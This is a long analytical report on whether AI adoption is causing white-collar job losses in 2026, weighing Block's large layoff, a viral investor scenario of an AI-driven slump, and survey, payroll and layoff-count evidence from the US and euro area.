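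That same week Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that most tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, treated this as one of a series of such predictions from AI leaders.

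Suleyman was talking about tasks, and a lawyer whose research and drafting are automated may still have clients to advise. But two weeks later, in an article about Block, Angelo described him as warning of widespread job displacement. Suleyman's division makes Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, so he had a commercial interest in people expecting rapid automation.

Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise of universal basic income, expected the country's roughly 70 million white-collar jobs to fall by 20% to 50%, or 14 million to 35 million jobs, over several years, according to Slashdot's *Andrew Yang Warns AI Will Displace Millions of White-Collar Workers* (2026). His evidence included a conversation with the unnamed head of a listed technology company, who was cutting 15% of staff and planned to cut another 20% in two years and 20% more two years after that. If each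 cut applies to the people still there, the company would shrink by 46% in four years, compared with the 41% that Block cut at once.

Yang argued that competition would spread the cuts because the stock market would "reward you if you cut headcount and punish you if you don't" (Scripps News). He also expected losses among people who depend on office workers, such as cleaners, food service staff and dry cleaners. On 25 February, the day before Block's announcement, *Ex–presidential candidate Andrew Yang warns that millions of white-collar workers will lose* (Fore, 2026) reported his view that an AI "jobpocalypse" had arrived.

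Investors were nervous too. Yang quoted one who advised selling any business made up of "people sitting at a desk looking at a computer". Software companies looked exposed because customers might use AI to build their own programs. Many of these companies also charge for each user, so they lose income whenever a customer cuts staff.

The scenario that drew most attention from Wall Street was CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), published on Sunday 22 February. It is written as a memo to investors from June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. The firm, which James van Geelen founded in 2023, wrote it with the investor Alap Shah and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". Three days later, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's fall in share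 prices might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

On the afternoon of 26 February, Fortune published *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which presented the trading firm's rebuttal as a decisive answer. The stock market closed less than half an hour later, and then Block announced its cuts.

### Why people cited Block

Block was growing when it cut two fifths of its staff, and it named AI as the reason. Dorsey predicted that most companies would do the same within a year. Most layoffs can easily be explained without AI, by falling sales or a shortage of cash, or are too small for outsiders to notice. Angelo wrote that Block's decision vindicated some of the fears of "AI doomers".

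Other chief executives had been less dramatic. Andy Jassy of Amazon had said in 2025 that his company would probably need fewer people as AI automated tasks. Marc Benioff of Salesforce had said he needed "less heads" after cutting 4,000 customer support jobs, about as many as Block cut. But Salesforce is many times Block's size, and its cuts were in one department.

Anton Korinek, an economist who studies the effects of advanced AI, saw a possible turning point. He told Fortune that AI's effects on jobs had been ambiguous in 2025, but the technology had advanced rapidly in the previous few months. If a few companies began cutting white-collar jobs, he said, competition might push others to follow. This is a more careful version of Yang's argument, because a rival with lower costs can undercut a company's prices however investors react.

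Block's cuts were much better evidence of what one management team believed than of what would happen to the economy. Eliminating 14 million jobs, the low end of Yang's range, would take more than 3,300 cuts of the same size. The rise in Block's shares seemed to confirm Yang's point about investors, although most companies that linked layoffs to AI saw no similar rise.

### From layoffs to a slump, step by step

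CitriniResearch called its central idea the "human intelligence displacement spiral". It runs as follows:

1. AI agents improve enough for companies to do the same work with fewer office staff. The memo dates the jump in coding tools to late 2025, as Dorsey and Jennings did.
2. Companies cut jobs. Their profit margins widen, their shares rise, and they put the savings into more AI.
3. Many of the people who lose their jobs take worse-paid ones. The memo imagines a product manager on $180,000 a year who ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. With so many people doing the same, pay in those jobs falls too.
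4. These workers spend less, and so do people who still have good jobs but fear losing them. Savings delay the effect by two or three quarters.
5. Companies that sell to consumers lose sales. To protect their margins they buy more AI and cut more jobs, which starts the next round.

The memo gives white-collar workers a large role because well-paid people do so much of the spending. It says the top tenth of earners account for more than half of all US consumer spending, and assumes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would reduce non-essential spending by 3% to 4%.

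An ordinary recession eventually corrects itself. If builders put up too many houses, for example, they stop building, interest rates fall and buyers return. CitriniResearch saw no such correction in a slump caused by AI, because weak sales would make companies keener to replace staff. In its example, a company cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its combined spending falls by 14% even though its AI budget quadruples, so the AI industry can boom during a slump.

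From 2027 the damage spreads to finance. Software companies default on loans that assumed their customers would keep renewing, and life insurers hold some of those loans. Then lenders start to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market, since even careful borrowers took out their loans expecting to keep their salaries. The government collects less in income and payroll taxes just as more people need help.

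In the memo, AI shopping agents avoid the 2% to 3% fees that shops pay on card purchases. That would threaten some of Block's revenue, because the company earns money from card payments through both Square and Cash App.

Block only partly fits the first two steps. Its margins and share price rose, but it bought back shares as well as investing in AI, and the buybacks gave investors money to spend or invest elsewhere.

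### What economists said in reply

Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026) treats AI as a productivity gain, like steam power or electricity. A company that can produce something more cheaply can lower the price, which leaves customers with money for other things, or it can keep the extra profit and invest it or pay it out. Company owners spend a smaller share of their income than wage earners do, but they do spend some of it.

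CitriniResearch's own examples support the point about prices. In its scenario, the commission that home buyers' agents charge falls from at least 2.5% to under 1%, which saves at least $6,000 on a $400,000 house. The memo describes the income that estate agents lose at length but barely covers what buyers do with the savings. But prices have not fallen yet. US inflation was still about 3.7% in late 2026, and Citadel Securities itself expected the construction of AI data centres to push prices up at first.

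The firm's accounting argument is weaker. It argues that if an economy produces more, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must also rise, so output cannot surge while total demand collapses. That is true by definition, but the memo doesn't describe both happening at once. In its scenario, investment in AI holds up demand at first, and output is shrinking by 2027. The identity does count against the memo's notion of "Ghost GDP", output that never circulates through the economy, because someone receives the income from everything that is sold.

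The historical argument against mass job loss is that when productivity rises, people buy more, which creates new work. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would cut the working week to 15 hours by the early twenty-first century. He was roughly right about productivity, but people mostly chose to buy more and better things instead of working so much less. CitriniResearch answers that every earlier wave of new jobs needed people to do them, whereas AI could learn the new jobs too. If it can do so cheaply, the historical precedent is a much weaker reason to expect new jobs for people.

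Adoption may also be slow. New technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, because reorganising a company is expensive. Survey data from the St. Louis Fed showed little change in the share of people using AI at work every day, and job adverts for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier. But the survey measures how often people use AI, not how much work it does for them. A company can also reorganise faster than average, as Block did after three weeks of planning.

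Citadel Securities added that a rush to automate would raise the price of computing power until some human workers became cheaper again. The effect is real, but the memo's imaginary AI agent costs only $200 a month and does the work of the $180,000-a-year product manager, so the agent's price would have to rise more than 75-fold before the human was cheaper.

The last reply is that governments would step in. In CitriniResearch's scenario, Congress argues over direct payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing while the slump deepens. Yang wanted a basic income. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects the Democrats, who won Congress in November, to propose job incentives and more training. Training would help little if AI could also do the jobs people trained for, but unemployment benefits and direct payments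 would support spending either way.

Lichtenberg also describes a less extreme possibility. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named "Engels' pause". The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky suggested that AI might cause another. Workers could then lose out for decades without mass unemployment, and none of the replies about total demand rules this out. Allen thinks the current pause began in the early 1970s, so AI could at most prolong it.

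### Which premises carry the argument

A spiral of falling wages and spending normally fades. In an invented example, companies cut $100 million in wages, but the people affected reduce their spending by only $60 million because they have savings, benefits or new jobs. If the businesses that lose those sales cut their own wage bills by half as much, the second round of wage cuts is $30 million. At the same rates, the third round is $9 million, and all the rounds together total about $143 million. The spiral continues at full strength only if each dollar of lost wages leads to at least another dollar of wage cuts.

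The calculation also leaves out the $100 million that the first companies saved. If shareholders, AI suppliers and customers spent $60 million of it in the same economy, total spending would not fall, although different people would do the spending.

So the spending loop alone is not enough to produce the memo's scenario. AI must also keep improving, so that companies make new cuts regardless of their sales, and it must take the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. All this must happen before new industries or government payments can make up the lost income. Speed matters most, because an economy can absorb the same number of job losses far more easily over twenty years than over two.

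Citadel Securities overstates the case when it concludes that the spiral requires "near-total labor substitution". Unemployment of 10.2% would be terrible, but it would mean only about 10 million more people out of work than in November 2026, equal to roughly 15% of Yang's 70 million white-collar jobs.

### US jobs from March to November

The table shows the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures collected in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

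| Month in 2026 | Change in jobs | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | –156,000 | 4.4% | 62.0% |
| March | +214,000 | 4.3% | 61.9% |
| April | +148,000 | 4.3% | 61.8% |
| May | +63,000 | 4.3% | 61.8% |
| June | +31,000 | 4.2% | 61.5% |
| July | –10,000 | 4.1% | 61.4% |
| August | +186,000 | 4.1% | 61.6% |
| September | +3,000 | 4.2% | 61.8% |
| October | +144,000 | 4.1% | 61.9% |
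| November | –6,000 | 4.0% | 61.8% |

Job growth was slow between March and November, when employers added 773,000 jobs, or about 86,000 a month. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected 90,000 new jobs in November. But the economy needed fewer new jobs than usual. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising.

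Unemployment can also fall because people give up looking for work. Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. But most of the fall in the participation rate came before March. If participation had stayed at its February level, about 550,000 more people would have been in the labour force in November. Even if none of them had found a job, unemployment would have been about 4.4%, the same as in February.

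Pay was less reassuring. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year, but prices rose faster, so the average worker's hourly pay bought slightly less. That fits an Engels' pause better than a healthy labour market, though one year of prices outpacing wages is not enough to establish such a pause.

White-collar employment was weak in some industries but did not collapse. It had been falling in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services since late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), which cites over-hiring during the pandemic as well as automation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows the information industry losing 23,000 jobs in August, nearly three times its recent average monthly loss. Yet unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over was 2.7%, the same as a year earlier. EconoTimes'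 *Consulting and Temporary Help Made Up Half of Business-Services Job Gain* (2026) reports that professional and business services added 70,000 jobs in October by the first estimate, about half of them in consulting and temporary help.

Layoffs stayed rare overall. In October employers laid off or dismissed about 1% of workers, close to a record low (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 41% fewer job cuts announced by US employers from January to November than a year earlier (Inland News Today, 2026, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*). But announced cuts jumped 71% in November, to 75,321 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

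Employers did blame AI much more often. They attributed 142,393 cuts to it in those eleven months, 21% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That is about twice as many as in the previous three years combined. Some of the increase may be AI-washing, but the count would also miss jobs that companies cut by not replacing people who leave. Still, the cuts attributed to AI averaged about 13,000 a month in an economy where roughly 1.6 million people a month are laid off or dismissed.

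The recession in CitriniResearch's memo does not begin until 2027, so low unemployment in 2026 does not refute it. Job openings are a fairer test. In the memo's scenario, they fell below 5.5 million in October 2026, with white-collar openings collapsing. The actual number was 7.7 million, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), and Irwin found that finance and professional services led the increase. AI models kept improving quickly over those months, as the memo assumed, so CitriniResearch was wrong about how soon employers would respond by hiring fewer office workers. Suleyman and Yang's 18-month predictions run until August 2027.

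## Do firms that adopt AI hire more people or fewer?

Most companies that used AI by early 2026 reported that it had not changed how many people they employed, and several studies found that the heaviest users were growing. It is hard to tell whether AI helped those companies grow or growing companies were quicker to buy it. The main evidence of harm is that US employers have been hiring fewer workers in their early twenties for the jobs most exposed to AI.

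### The European Central Bank's survey

Six days after Block's announcement, Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), two economists at the European Central Bank, published a blog post that seemed to contradict Dorsey. They wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that companies that use AI heavily "tend, on average, to hire rather than fire". RTÉ and other outlets reported it. The post mentions job cuts at Amazon and Target but not at Block.

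The figures come from a regular survey about companies' access to finance, which the ECB runs with the European Commission. In December 2025, interviewers asked senior managers at 5,067 companies in 12 euro-area countries whether their firm made no use of AI, very infrequent or experimental use, moderate use or significant use. About 70% of firms used AI to some extent, but only 7% reported significant use, according to the full study that followed in July, *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues.

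Lebastard and Sondermann tested whether firms that used AI were more likely to have added staff than firms that did not. They adjusted for size, age, country and industry, and for changes in each firm's sales, profits, investment and outlook. Overall, AI users were no more or less likely than non-users to add staff. But firms that made significant use of AI were about 4% more likely to add staff, and firms that had invested in AI, about a quarter of the total, were nearly 2% more likely.

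These effects are small. The economists' chart shows them as changes in probability, so if 20 of every 100 comparable firms were adding staff (an invented figure), about 24 of every 100 heavy AI users would have been. Small firms accounted for the whole effect. Among large firms (at least 250 employees in this survey), AI made no difference to employment.

The result also depended on why a firm used AI. Firms that used it for research and innovation tended to hire. Those that used it to reduce labour costs hired less and laid off more, but these firms made up only 15% of AI users, according to Lebastard and Sondermann.

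That share may be too low. Managers could give two main reasons for using AI, yet the percentages for the five possible reasons add up to exactly 100 in two of the three country groups that Ferrando and colleagues describe. That would happen if each figure were a share of answers rather than of firms. If so, up to 30% of AI-using firms may have named labour costs. Large and medium-sized firms gave this reason more often than small ones.

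### How Block and the survey can both be right

Dorsey claimed that the tools had recently changed what a company could do, and that most companies would respond within a year. The survey is a poor test of either claim because it covers the last months of 2025. Block's leaders said AI models had improved sharply around the start of December, so few of the surveyed firms could have reorganised around the new models before they answered.

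Managers also gave their plans for the next year, which differed little between firms that used AI and firms that did not. This counts a little against Dorsey's prediction, but plans can change quickly. If the ECB had surveyed Block in November 2025, three months before the cuts, it would probably have recorded a growing company with no plans for mass layoffs.

The survey covers non-financial companies in the euro area, so it would not have included Block. Most firms in it are small or medium-sized, while Block had about 40 times as many employees as the smallest firms that count as large.

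Another limitation is that Lebastard and Sondermann measured whether a firm's workforce had grown, not by how much. Suppose 100 firms each employ 100 people. Sixty hire one person each, 39 change nothing, and one lays off 80. Total employment falls by 20, even though 60 firms grew and only one shrank. A few cuts as deep as Block's could therefore offset hiring at many other firms without changing the survey's result much.

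Block's cut is not a good reason to dismiss the survey either. Block made the news because its cut was so large, whereas a firm that buys AI software and hires two more people does not. If 4,200 such firms hired one person each, they would offset Block's cut, and the euro area has millions of companies. Block also had other reasons to cut jobs, so it isn't a clear example of AI's effect on employment. Its cut is also consistent with the survey, in which firms using AI to save on labour tended to shrink.

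### Do growing companies adopt AI first?

A small design agency that wins a large contract might hire three people and buy AI tools to handle the extra work. A researcher would see a firm that uses AI heavily and is hiring, although the contract caused both. If many firms are like this, AI users will grow faster than other firms even if AI has no effect on jobs.

There is good reason to think this happens. In *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don’t?*, Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia (2026) used the same ECB survey and found that firms under ten years old reported intensive use more often than older ones. Intensive users more often said they used AI for growth and innovation, while firms at an early stage of adoption tended to mention lower costs and efficiency.

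Lebastard and Sondermann adjust for sales and outlook, which solves part of the problem by comparing the agency with other firms whose sales are also rising. They can't adjust for every difference, such as an ambitious founder or a product about to go on sale. And if AI helped a firm sell more and the firm hired people as a result, comparing it only with firms whose sales rose equally would leave some of those jobs out of AI's estimated effect.

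The best American attempt to solve this problem uses spending records instead of managers' answers. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Kharazian, Simon and Stevens studied 21,559 US companies that pay bills or card charges through Ramp, a financial software company. They counted a company as an AI adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They matched the spending to monthly employment figures that Revelio Labs builds from people's public online profiles.

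The researchers estimate that the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee had 10.2% more staff over the following two years than they would otherwise have had. Entry-level staff at these companies rose by 12%. The companies that spent less showed no detectable change.

The researchers found that adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing before they bought AI, so comparing them with companies that never bought it would be misleading. They instead compared each group of adopters with similar spenders that had not yet adopted AI but later did. The estimated gains were smaller than in a comparison with companies that never adopted AI, which suggests that the simpler comparison attributes to AI some growth that would have happened anyway.

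Their method still doesn't account for why a company adopted AI when it did. A start-up that has just raised money may begin hiring and buying AI tools in the same month, while a similar start-up that will raise money next year does neither yet. AI would then seem to have caused the first company's growth. The records also end in February 2026, so a company they followed for a full two years must have adopted AI by early 2024, long before the tools that Dorsey credited. Kharazian and colleagues write that their results "counter predictions that AI adoption will lead to broad job loss", which is too strong for evidence about mostly older tools at companies that were already growing.

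Employee numbers can also miss lost freelance work. Kharazian and colleagues describe earlier research with Ramp's data in which companies that had relied heavily on online freelancers spent less on them and more on AI after ChatGPT appeared. For each dollar they stopped spending on freelancers, they spent about three cents more on AI. Such a company could be hiring staff while paying fewer people overall.

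In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) studied more than 12,000 European firms and tried to separate the effect of AI from other differences between firms that adopt it and firms that don't. They estimate that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% and did not reduce employment. Medium-sized and large firms got most of the benefit. This is fairly strong evidence that firms can use AI to produce more without cutting jobs, but they limit their conclusion to the short run.

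Firms that adopt AI may take business from their rivals, so even a perfect estimate of how adoption changes each firm's employment would not show its effect on total employment. Suppose two delivery companies employ 100 people each. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 110 people, while its rival shrinks to 80. Together they now employ 190 people, ten fewer than before, even though the adopter grew.

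### What executives report and expect

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI*. Roughly 70% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

The executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that it would raise their firm's productivity by 1.4% and its output by 0.8%, and reduce its employment by 0.7%. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. The executives' forecast deserves more weight because they know more about their companies' plans, but most of them had seen little effect from AI when they made it.

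A predicted 0.7% fall in employment is compatible with Block's 41% cut. If all firms were the same size, and one in 59 cut as deeply as Block while the other 58 cut nobody, total employment would fall by 0.7%.

Larger firms seem more likely to cut jobs. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 executives, whose companies expected small job losses from AI on balance. Larger companies expected to reduce routine clerical jobs more, and smaller ones to add more technical jobs. Similarly, in the ECB survey, only small firms were more likely to hire if they used AI. These differences are another reason not to apply an average for all firms to a company of Block's size.

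The largest survey comes from the US Census Bureau. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 American businesses, collected mainly between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Two thirds of those firms used it only to help people with their tasks, and just 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment.

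But firms that used AI in more parts of the business, or had invested more in it, were more likely to report such a reduction. This seems to conflict with the European finding that heavy users and investors hire more. Both could be true if heavy use makes both expansion and cuts more common. The surveys also measured different things, since the Census Bureau asked whether AI had led to job losses, while the European economists looked at whether a firm had grown for any reason.

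The main weakness of the Census survey is its low response rate, about 10%. Businesses that were laying off workers may have been less willing to respond, which would make job losses look rarer than they are.

Surveys disagree on how many firms use AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census figure of 18% with 78% from a November 2025 survey of US executives. Much of the difference comes from weighting. The Census counts a café and a bank as one firm each, while the executive survey gives the bank more weight because it employs more people. When Bonney and colleagues weighted their results by employment, the 18% became 32%. Differences in question wording and in who responded probably explain much of the rest.

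Some firms counted as non-users in the job studies have employees who use AI on their own. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, more than the share of firms using it in a business function. If AI is changing both the users and the supposed non-users, comparing the two groups will understate its effect, whether that effect is good or bad.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

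Payroll records measure employment without relying on managers' answers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers each month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work an AI language model could affect, then tracks employment in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

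| Group of workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about –11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |

The first two rows show no sign of mass job loss. Among young workers, however, employment in the exposed occupations fell from 100 to 89, when it would have risen to 110 if it had kept pace with the other occupations. Since 89 is about 81% of 110, the researchers describe young workers' employment in exposed jobs as 19% below where it would otherwise be. Part of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs.

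Employers mostly caused the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, whereas Block cut existing staff. A company that hires 20 graduates a year instead of 40 doesn't have to announce a layoff, so AI could be reducing opportunities without causing many layoffs like Block's. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them. Where they used it more as an aid, employment held steady or rose, especially for experienced workers.

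Fortune reported that critics objected as soon as the first version came out in August 2025. The researchers acknowledge several of the problems and call the results descriptive. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education. Trends in exposed and less exposed occupations already differed somewhat before ChatGPT's release, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, perhaps because the researchers' sample leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period and includes few very small ones.

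AI is probably responsible for some of the gap. Higher interest rates, a common alternative explanation, led technology companies to hire less, but the gap remains when technology firms and computer jobs are excluded, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. The study can't establish how much of the gap is due to AI, because it measures which occupations AI could affect, not which employers had adopted it.

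Kharazian and colleagues found a 12% rise in entry-level staff, which may be compatible with the ADP findings. They defined entry-level by a job's seniority, so the category includes older people and jobs that AI barely affects. Their sample also leans towards fast-growing technology companies, whereas the ADP sample contains more large employers. Young people could be finding work at fast-growing technology companies while large employers hire fewer of them.

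A Danish study gives a more precise result for an earlier period. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on either and could rule out changes larger than 2%. But the study covers chatbot use only up to late 2024, and the effects of a chatbot that helps someone write an email are a poor guide to the effects of agents that can complete a whole task.

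### Did later data change the picture?

These studies agree that AI had not caused broad job losses by early 2026. Those that compare large and small firms also suggest that the large ones are less likely to hire because of AI, or more likely to cut routine jobs. The studies disagree mostly about the firms that use AI most, which were growing in the European survey and in Ramp's records but were more likely to report job losses in the Census survey.

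The payroll study is the only one that follows employment well past February 2026. The gap it measures for young workers widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. There was still no comparable gap for experienced workers, although Block's cuts included experienced people. If many companies had copied Block in the spring, employment among older workers in exposed jobs would probably have at least started to fall.

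The ECB's July paper draws on the same 2025 surveys as the March blog post. Ferrando and colleagues report that significant users of AI expected to increase their staff by about 1.1 percentage points more than non-users over the next 12 months. The estimate is too imprecise to be much help, and the researchers warn that their snapshot cannot show whether AI will displace workers later.

AI use has grown since then. In another ECB survey, reported in The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026), the share of euro area workers who use AI doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Users said it saved them a median of three hours a week, or nearly 8% of their working time. A firm would need about 13 such employees to free up the hours of one full-time worker, and it could cut that job only if the others could cover that person's work in their spare hours.

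American businesses have moved more slowly. TechInformed reports that just over 21% of them used AI in the second quarter of 2026, up only a few points from the start of the year. But that figure doesn't change when a company that already uses AI starts using it far more heavily. The 7% of European firms that reported significant use in December 2025 is a more useful number for Dorsey's argument. If that share has risen since the models improved, a new round of the survey could show whether the firms that have since become significant users are still hiring.

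## Have most companies done the same?

Most companies have not cut staff as Block did, and there is almost no chance that they will by the deadline Jack Dorsey set. Employers have cited AI for far more job cuts since February 2026, but the known cuts are nearly all much smaller than Block's. Companies that expect AI to shrink their workforce seem to be planning for this to happen over several years, not one.

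### What Dorsey predicted

In Block's 26 February letter to shareholders, Dorsey wrote that within the next year most companies would "reach the same conclusion and make similar structural changes". He had concluded that a much smaller team using AI tools can do more work and do it better. That one-year period ends in late February 2027.

He did not define "companies" or "similar". Most American employers have fewer than ten staff, and a café with five people has little structure to change. It is fairer to test the prediction mainly on larger companies. Three standards seem reasonable for what they would have to do:

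- cut around 40% of their staff, as Block did
- make a large cut, of at least 10%, and give AI as a reason
- reorganise around AI, whether or not they cut any jobs

The second is probably closest to what Dorsey meant. He made the prediction while explaining a huge job cut, so a company that reorganised and kept everyone would not have reached his conclusion. But he didn't give a percentage, and requiring every company to match Block's would be a harsh test.

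### Which companies cited AI?

The table compares Block with three companies that later tied job cuts to AI. Atlassian makes software for managing projects, and Acrisure is an insurance broker that also sells financial technology. Their figures come from *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), a running list last updated in October 2026.

| Company | Announced in 2026 | Size of the cut | What the company said about AI |
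|---|---|---|---|
| Block | February | More than 4,000 jobs, about 41% of staff | AI tools let a much smaller team do more |
| Atlassian | March | 1,600 jobs, 10% of staff | The cut was a response to the "AI era" |
| Acrisure | May | About 2,250 jobs, 11% of staff | It had to keep up the pace of its AI investment |
| Procter & Gamble | November | 20% to 30% of product-supply staff by 2030 | AI was one of its reasons |

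The insurer Allstate also cited AI as a factor in its job cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). CFi.CN groups Snap, the company behind Snapchat, with Block and Atlassian as technology companies that made large cuts because of AI.

Atlassian and Acrisure each cut about a quarter as large a share of their workforce as Block did. Procter & Gamble's percentage is closer to Block's, but it applies to only one part of the company, which has about four years to reach it. A 30% reduction over four years is about 8.5% a year, and the company could achieve much of that by not replacing people who leave.

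None of the three companies appears to have named Block as its model. Greg Williams, Acrisure's chief executive, came closest when he said the company had to push ahead "as other leading organizations accelerate in this direction". But he also said Acrisure had made its first large AI investment in 2020, so he was presenting the cut as part of the company's own plan. Mike Cannon-Brookes, who runs Atlassian, said it had spared people with "transferable skills", which suggests he wanted to change the mix of staff as well as reduce their number.

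Some companies had cited AI for job cuts before Block did. In January 2026 the chemical maker Dow attributed a large cut to AI and automation, as Blumenfeld reported for the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The home-services website Angi cut about 350 jobs that month, citing "AI-driven efficiency improvements". Some of the later cuts would therefore probably have happened without Block's example.

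Duarte counts 172,871 jobs in AI-linked cuts announced by 37 companies worldwide between January and early October 2026, already 15% more than in all of 2025. But even if all 37 companies were in the S&P 500, they would make up only 7% of it.

The list's criteria are also loose. It includes ASML, which makes chipmaking machines and cut 1,700 jobs, or 3.8% of its staff, while reporting record orders because of the AI boom. In the statement Duarte quotes, ASML's finance chief describes acting "at a moment of strength" and does not mention AI doing anyone's work. But a list built from company announcements and press reports will also miss many smaller employers.

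### Leaders who disagreed and companies that reversed

Some executives had rejected the idea of replacing staff with AI before Block's cuts. In August 2025 Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud computing business, called replacing junior employees with AI one of the dumbest things he had ever heard. He argued that junior employees cost the least, use AI tools the most, and become the experienced staff a company needs ten years later.

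Amazon as a whole then cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in two rounds, in October 2025 and January 2026. Beth Galetti, a senior vice president, gave advances in AI as one reason the company could operate with fewer people. Garman had objected only to replacing junior staff, so his position doesn't strictly conflict with hers, but his remark was a poor guide to what Amazon would do.

Other companies had tried replacing people with AI, then partly reversed the decision. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again, after its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that concentrating on cost had lowered quality. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in 2025 after introducing an AI phone system. It then let the staff stay, admitting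 that it had been wrong to treat their jobs as redundant.

Both companies were using older and weaker AI than Block had in 2026. Both reversals also concerned customer service, whereas Block's February cut fell most heavily on software development. The reversals are more relevant to the jobs Block cut in November, which included customer operations. Klarna took more than a year to change course, so it is too early to conclude that companies that cut jobs in 2026 won't do the same.

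### How many job cuts do employers blame on AI?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. The table shows the cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026. Most of the figures come from the firm's own reports, including its *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). The April figure is from CME Group (2026), the July figure from Supply & Demand Chain Executive (2026) and the October figure from Human Resources Director. The approximate figures for January to March and September are calculated from percentages and running totals.

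| Month in 2026 | Job cuts attributed to AI | All announced job cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | about 7,600 | 108,435 | 7% |
| February | about 4,900 | 48,307 | about 10% |
| March | about 15,200 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August | 3,462 | 52,881 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9% |
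| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

If the firm included Block's announcement in its February count, Block accounted for most of that month's AI total. The count then rose quickly, and AI was the most common reason given for job cuts from March to July. By the end of May, employers had blamed AI for more cuts than in all of 2025. At that point, it was reasonable to think that other companies were starting to follow Dorsey, as he had predicted.

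The count then fell by 97% between May and October. That is hard to reconcile with most companies moving towards the same decision, particularly since AI models were improving throughout. The drop may partly reflect the timing of a few large announcements, because layoffs are not spread evenly over the year.

November's rise may also come largely from a few companies. Blumenfeld reports that makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts, their most in any month since at least 2012, and that cuts in Ohio rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble is based in Ohio, so its plan probably accounts for most of both figures. The firm that compiles the figures counts a multiyear plan in full when the employer announces it. If it classified most of Procter & Gamble's cuts under AI, more than half of November's AI total could be jobs that one company intends to cut gradually by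 2030.

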